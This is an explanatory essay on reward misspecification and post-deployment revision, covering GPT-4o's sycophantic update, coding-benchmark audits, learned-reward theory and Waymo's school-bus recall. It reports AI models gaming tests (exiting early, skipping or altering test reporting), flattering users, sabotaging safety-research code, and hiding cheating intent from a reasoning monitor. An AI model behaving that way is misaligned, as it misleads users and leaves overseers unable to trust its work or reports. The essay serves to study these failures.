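| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Suppose approval starts with no weight and two changes each raise its weight by 20 percentage points. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one, so a team that tested the changes separately would accept both, even though the flattering answer scores higher when they are combined.

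The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small share of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy.

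OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

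The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving, so late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

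The company then changed its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the deployment process.
- Staff impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates get an extra test phase with volunteers.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, and lists their known limitations.

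In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But disagreement among users does not explain this failure, because OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and neither its reward signals nor its launch tests enforced them.

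All this comes from OpenAI's own account, published a week after the release. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the company has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. OpenAI was still working on the problem eighteen months later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 29 October 2026 the company updated the version of GPT-6 that free users get, partly to reduce overly flattering language.

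### When the model learns to pass the tests

Computer code can be checked by a program, which seems to avoid the problem of models flattering humans. A *unit test* runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one, and a developer can give a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. This resembles the proof checker, except that unit tests try only some of the possible inputs, and the model's code often runs on the same system as the tests, where it may be able to interfere with them.

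*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that learned to end a program before the tests ran, or to have the tests skipped. The researchers used a second model to detect the cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it read the reasoning that the first model wrote before acting, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then added a penalty for suspicious reasoning to the reward. With enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention, so the revision made the cheating harder to detect.

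In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to exit early with a code that signals success, to return an object that counts as equal to anything, and to change how the testing software reports its results.

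As the cheating became common, the model also did worse on tests for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary preference training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. As in the lava example, the training had covered only some of the environments that mattered.

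When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that the model no longer associated cheating with breaking the rules. The reward was the same with or without this wording, so the effect of a faulty reward depends partly on the accompanying instructions. The researchers deliberately chose vulnerable environments and taught the model about the cheats, so their results show what can happen in production environments, but not how often it happens in normal training.

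Companies rarely publish the changes they make to their training tests, though they sometimes report the results. Anthropic disclosed in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the tested cases. In May 2025 it reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

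The tests used in benchmarks are better documented publicly. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks the repair with unit tests taken mostly from the project's own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of these tasks. It rejected about two thirds, mainly because the descriptions were vague or the tests were unfair, and released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

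In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, for example by calling a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, they checked for features that weren't in the description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked difficult tasks, but the 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

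The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found in another 2026 audit that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Checks written in code can therefore contain many errors even after professionals have reviewed them once.

A flawed benchmark misleads people about a finished model but doesn't change the model. The same flaws matter in training because developers build many training tasks the same way, from a description and a set of tests. Suppose a model solves a task correctly 80% of the time, but the tests reject three out of four correct solutions. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of 0.2. A trick that passes the tests half the time earns 0.5, so training favours the trick. If the tests accepted every correct solution, honest attempts would earn 0.8 and training would favour them instead. Tests that wrongly reject good code can therefore encourage cheating,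 even if they are no easier to cheat than fair tests.

Cheating also makes measurements of ability hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider the figures robust.

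The range is so wide because METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve on which the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve then crosses 50% at about 11 hours, which is the model's horizon. Suppose the model also passed another 22% of the 16-hour tasks by cheating. Counting those passes as successes would raise its rate on 16-hour tasks to 67% and its horizon to about 290 hours, roughly 25 times as long.

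### Rubrics

Many answers can't be tested by running them, and a general preference doesn't show what was good or bad about an answer. A *rubric* breaks the judgment into criteria. In a common version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

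Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for being brief. An answer that omits only the ambulance advice gets 3/8, or 0.375. If the doctor who wrote the rubric forgot to include a dangerous drug interaction, an answer that doesn't mention it loses no points.

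Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published some of its grading rubrics in *Kimi K2* (2025). To prevent reward hacking, two of the rules forbid answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they are good answers. But Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage hedging.

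### Written descriptions of behaviour

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe the intended behaviour in ordinary language. OpenAI published its first version in 2024 and has since revised it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Releasebot's copy of them give the dates of the recent revisions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Added rules for models that take actions: stay within the agreed scope, and limit and disclose irreversible side effects |
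| 27 October 2025 | Extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarified how to handle false premises, added a section on the model's capabilities and limits, and removed outdated advice for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised the document around five values and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style |

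Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Most changes respond to public feedback, problems found in development, new policies or new products. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour it expects from its models within three months.

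The company gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the document. Training may lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Real use includes rare cases that appear only at scale, and no training process can cover them all.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The tests are meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each.

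Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude, a list of separate principles, in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The new version explains the reasons for the intended behaviour and keeps strict rules for a few especially dangerous cases. Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues, outside experts and several Claude models.

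Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives an example of how a narrow rule can go wrong. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest, may learn more generally to protect itself instead of helping people. Anthropic accepts that judgment has drawbacks too, since it is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

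OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

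The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Hart thought that someone would have to make a choice in such cases.

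Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and future versions can learn from this material. The training signal therefore depends on how Claude interprets the text. If Claude misreads a passage the same way every time, stating the goal more clearly won't help until someone notices the mistake.

### Does learning the reward solve the problem?

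Learning a reward means that engineers don't have to choose every weight by hand. But *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to very bad behaviour. This can happen because researchers measure the average error on training or test data, while the optimised model may produce answers that are very rare in that data.

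Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers to a question, all equally common in the data. The true reward is 0.5 for 999 of them and 0 for the last one, which is dangerous. A reward model scores the 999 correctly but scores the dangerous answer as 1. Its average error is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a language model that maximises this reward will give the dangerous answer every time, which is the worst possible result.

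A small enough error does guarantee low regret, but it may have to be extremely small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error and $p_{\min}$ the share of the data taken up by the rarest answer. The error on any one answer can then be as large as $\varepsilon / p_{\min}$, and in this example

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

With 1,000 equally common answers, an average error of 0.001 allows a regret of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error must be below 0.0001. Real language models can write far more answers than any dataset contains, so $p$ is effectively zero for most answers and the bound is useless.

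Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y) \, e^{\hat{r}(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability and $\hat{r}(y)$ is the learned reward. If the starting model gives the dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 raises this to 13%, and a weaker penalty of 0.05 raises it to 96%. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Fluri and colleagues prove that low error still doesn't guarantee low regret with this kind of penalty.

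These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how often they occur. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a related effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. Bigger reward models and more data gave better results. The exact curves may not apply to human judges, but the experiment shows that the problem can arise with ordinary training methods.

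There is still a good case for learned rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but writing a reward function for one would be hard. For open-ended conversation, nobody has written a formula that could plausibly replace human judgment.

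Developers can also retrain the reward model as the language model changes. In the example above, the dangerous answer made up 0.1% of the original data. Once the language model gives that answer 96% of the time, almost any new sample will include it, and people can mark it down. The reward model's error on that answer can then be at most about 1.04 times its average error, down from a possible 1,000 times. Developers can therefore revise a learned reward repeatedly, as they do a hand-written one, by collecting new comparisons instead of changing weights. Nobody has to foresee the dangerous answer for this to work, but someone has to recognise that it is dangerous when it appears.

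GPT-4o's users often didn't recognise flattery as a fault, which is one argument for having a written objective as well as user ratings. Without one, OpenAI could have mistaken high ratings for proof that the update was an improvement. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone can't settle questions of value, so people need a public text they can debate and change. Its staff have found that they can often agree once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to see where they differ.

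## Does revision end once a system is deployed?

Revision can end for a closed task such as chess, because neither the rules nor the meaning of a win will change. In most other tasks, a reward function that has stopped causing problems can cause them again. The environment may change, sometimes because of the system itself, or engineers may use the same reward with a stronger optimiser. When engineers forbid one bad behaviour, the system may switch to a similar one that is still allowed.

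### Systems that change their surroundings

A car that nobody has altered can start failing when it reaches a city with more snow. A system can also change its surroundings because many people use it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) call this *exogenous feedback* in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They cite Los Gatos, California, where routing software contributed to congestion by sending drivers along a shortcut that couldn't handle the traffic.

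Suppose the main road takes 15 minutes in any traffic, while a back street takes 5 minutes plus 1 minute for every 50 cars an hour. An app earns reward for each minute it saves a driver. In a trial with 50 cars an hour, the back street takes 6 minutes and each driver saves 9. After release, the app keeps sending cars there until traffic reaches 500 cars an hour and the back street is no faster than the main road. Nobody saves any time, and the back street's residents have 500 cars an hour passing their homes. The reward function is the same as in the trial, but the trial was too small to show this result.

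Systems that learn from their own results can also distort the data they learn from. If software sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, the patrols will record more arrests there, which seems to justify sending even more. Gilbert and colleagues think that designers can rarely account for all such effects in the reward function, because the system would need to observe a great deal and plan very far ahead.

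This problem is plausible on large platforms, but it is hard to show how much of the harm the objective causes. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) describe how YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, with over 70% of views coming from recommendations, while critics accused it of radicalising viewers. They also ask, about Facebook, whether political instability comes from the choice of metric or just from the presence of conspiracy videos.

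### A stronger optimiser for the same reward

Even in a fixed environment, a reward function that works with a weak optimiser may fail with a strong one. Suppose a planner draws $N$ possible runs at random and picks the one with the highest proxy reward. For most runs, the proxy reward equals the true reward, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. But one run in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the proxy and receives a proxy reward of 2, although its true reward is 0.

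| Runs considered | Average proxy reward of the chosen run | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

If an engineer approved this planner at 30 runs and then bought a faster computer, the proxy reward would go up while the behaviour got worse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with a badly wrong score, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported it for learned reward models.

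The best-known study of this effect is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies for four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

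| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as the networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No harm |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Dropped suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Dropped suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Dropped suddenly |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No harm |
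| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Dropped suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No harm |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No harm |
| Insulin | Counts the risk to health but not the cost | Fell without a sudden change |

In the third traffic task, the network controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road, and simulated human drivers control the rest. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

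To see why stopping scores better, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and cover the next kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the stopped car takes ten minutes. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 23.8 metres per second, but it also lengthens the average journey from 50 to about 67 seconds.

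Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would not have predicted it. Checking whether the proxy usually agrees with the true reward might not have helped either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks.

The five harmful results out of nine don't give a rate for real projects, since the researchers chose the flaws. The count also depends on what they chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which the researchers count as harm because they imagined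 a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger networks' treatment.

Better optimisation sometimes helped. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to avoid shooting flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points. The proxy that undervalued smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but it reduced the true reward when the researchers trained an agent for longer. A reward that works under one kind of improvement can therefore fail under another.

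Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a similar experiment on a language model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. Its pass rate on those tests climbed to 86%. On the complete tests, which were not used in training, its pass rate peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%.

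A much smaller mistake can also stay hidden until late in training. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), the training reward required a model's answers to contain certain formatting tags, while the final evaluation required each tag to appear exactly once. The model eventually began adding unnecessary tags, and its test results became erratic between steps 2,500 and 3,000, so a check early in training would probably have found little wrong.

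The evidence on model size is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained against an unreliable grader. During training, a panel of reference judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly credited. That share rose by about 25 percentage points at every model size, although the larger models gave better answers overall. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training raised the visible reward without improving a hidden safety score, and that this held for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

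Two comparisons of finished models found opposite trends as capability increased. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding agents had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests, although even the strongest had some gap. In *CheatBench* (2026), earlier and less capable agents came across fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat, and they cheated less often on matched examples.

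These results are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's ability from the effect of training on a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues trained different networks on the same reward. *SpecBench* and *CheatBench* compare models that various companies trained in various ways, and a more capable model may better understand what a specification implies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that optimising a flawed reward harder often does damage after a certain point, but not that larger models are always worse.

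The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *CheatBench* ran several models both in their own company's *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, and in a general one. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in one harness and 96.6% in the other, while GPT-6 Astra's rates differed by no more than three percentage points. The advice to retest an unchanged reward after switching algorithms therefore also applies after switching harnesses.

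### Patches that leave a way round

When engineers find a bad behaviour, the obvious repair is to add a penalty for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy* that this often produces a slightly different version of the same problem. Suppose a system maximises $U$, its best option $X$ turns out to be harmful, and the designers add a penalty $P$ that covers $X$. The system then chooses

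$$X' = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,U(x) - P(x)\,\big]$$

If engineers penalize an option $X$, the system is likely to choose something very similar that just avoids the penalty, because options close to $X$ often score well for the same reason $X$ did. For example, if a system that is supposed to make people happy can't give them heroin, it may look for another drug with much the same effect.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he expects this to keep happening:

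- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one route leads it to look for others.
- The domain is too complicated for anyone to describe all the options similar to the forbidden one.
- The designers have no exact definition of a good outcome to give the system.

Patching can work when one of these conditions fails. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants a program to avoid the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that only one is the centre. Chess is too complicated for that, but a program with an exact definition of checkmate doesn't need a patch for every bad move. But the definition helps only if the program can use it. Yudkowsky imagines a weak early program that keeps throwing away its queen on the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may throw the queen away on the left edge.

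Whether patching ends also depends on the side effects of each repair. Suppose 10 unwanted behaviours score higher than the wanted one, and each patch removes one of them. Without side effects, 10 patches are enough. If each patch also opens $b$ new loopholes on average, the expected total is

$$10 + 10b + 10b^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-b} \qquad (b < 1)$$

This comes to 20 patches when $b$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. When $b$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. New abilities make the problem worse because they add options that no earlier patch was designed to handle.

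A comment on the blog post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example in which $b$ may have been above 1. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. It found that damaged warships could swap places with the supply ships at the rear, a legal move that players had made only in desperation. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that involved having a damaged ship sink itself so that it didn't slow the fleet.

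Beigi and colleagues tested the argument more directly. When they blocked some of the cheats their coding model had learned, it switched to those that still earned reward. Training on the complete tests suppressed the cheating, but the cheating returned quickly when they restored the flawed tests. The experiment had only three planted loopholes, so it shows that a model can switch from one to another but not how often real patches fail.

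The same blog post suggests having the system learn the general rule behind its patches. If a cleaning robot's designers forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vase. One commenter objects that competent people would write a broader rule from the start, which is a fair objection in the vase example. Another points out that the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, for instance, the simplest explanation is that the reward comes from the button press.

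Yudkowsky would rather give a system a list of approved kinds of behaviour than a growing list of forbidden ones. A list of approved kinds avoids the search for a nearby loophole, but it also rejects useful behaviour that nobody has approved yet.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Official documents give a fairly detailed account of one revision after release. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A car would slow or stop for the bus, then drive on before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm.

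The software has features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car was waiting, the software sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it. These features had existed for some time without causing the problem, which appeared only with a release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

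A change in prediction can expose a bad trade-off. Suppose the car loses 50 points for leaving a school bus too early and 200 for blocking a priority vehicle. If the old software estimates a 5% chance that the car is blocking the bus, the expected penalty for staying is 10 points, so the car waits. If the new software estimates a 40% chance, the expected penalty for staying rises to 80 points, so the car drives on. Raising the penalty for leaving above 200 would make the car wait even if it were certain that it was blocking the bus. Waymo describes its fix similarly, saying that the car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. However, Waymo has not published any such penalties, and its software may not work by adding them up.

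NHTSA began investigating on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by 24 November, when Topka wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Government Technology reported the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix.

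The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the new software, so they needed no further work. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Violations continued after the recall. Austin had counted 23 in total by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since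 March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

The public record suggests that a wrong priority, together with the change in prediction that exposed it, contributed to the violations in autumn 2025. It doesn't show whether that priority came from a weight in a cost function, a hand-written rule or something the software had learned, and the space for the cause in the recall report is blank.

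At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

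Changing a reward's weights would not have corrected the worker's answer, although Waymo could design the car to require better evidence before moving. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the other incidents that followed the fix. The repeated violations are therefore not evidence that the cars circumvented the fix.

### Managing revision after release

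Waymo's own monitoring found the first known incident, on 22 September. Its engineers traced the fault in October, after noticing that cars were passing stopped school buses more often. The first cars got the fix 44 days after the first incident, and the last got it after 56 days. Monitoring worked here because passing a school bus is easy to define and count, but it would not have found a fault that nobody was measuring.

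Researchers have tried to detect unfamiliar faults automatically. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people trust. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Beigi and colleagues asked their coding model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Its answers increasingly reflected the loopholes before cheating became common, and they helped predict how much the model would cheat later. This could give engineers an earlier warning, but the researchers tested it only where they already knew all the loopholes.

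A *staged release*, in which a company updates a few machines first, limits the harm from a new fault, but it is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the school-bus fault. If all 3,067 cars were in use throughout those 51 days, that is about one citation per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a week-long trial of the faulty release on a tenth of the fleet would have had about a 15% chance of producing at least one citation. The chance of noticing the fault was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation, but the trial could easily have missed it.

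A company can also keep the system out of the environments where it fails. After problems around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, according to its later recall filing with NHTSA. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Restricting the system is safer than leaving a suspected fault in use, but customers lose part of the service in the meantime.

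*Regression tests* run each new version on situations in which earlier versions failed. In the example of the lorry and the queue, rerunning the lorry scene would have shown the engineer that a line penalty of 600 breaks an earlier repair. Regression tests reduce $b$ in the formula for patches by catching repairs that bring back old faults. OpenAI similarly added sycophancy tests after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But a regression test covers only what its author wrote into it. A test for one of the three cheats in the coding experiment would have passed once the model had switched to another.

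The car industry also has a standard for the *safety of the intended functionality*, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe in some situations. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to make the known hazardous situations safer and search for unknown ones, and this work continues after release. The school-bus fault fits the standard's subject because the features involved were working as Waymo had designed them.

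Nobody can count the unknown hazardous situations directly. The standard leaves manufacturers to set and justify a target, and statistical limits such as the $3/n$ bound then restrict what they can conclude from failure-free tests. Public evidence that following the standard reduces accidents is hard to find.

Gilbert and colleagues propose *Reward Reports*, documents that record what a system is optimising and why. The system's designers would update its report for as long as the system is in use.

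| Section | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward function is in force |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, the metrics they only monitor, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the designers chose and scaled the reward terms, and which effects they left out |
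| Evaluation | The tests, and how well these predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | The date of the next review, the events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes |

The log gives the date of each change and the reason for it. A change can be prompted by a metric crossing a safety threshold or a complaint from a group with the right to demand an audit. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Writing it raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. The researchers also want regulators to use these reports when they oversee safety-critical systems.

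Four worked examples of the idea show that designers can fill in such a report, but not that doing so prevents failures. In the school-bus case, the August release apparently changed only the car's predictions, not its priorities, so a log of changes to the objective would not have included it. A report might have caught the fault if it had required a review, after every change in prediction, of the priorities that depend on it, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.
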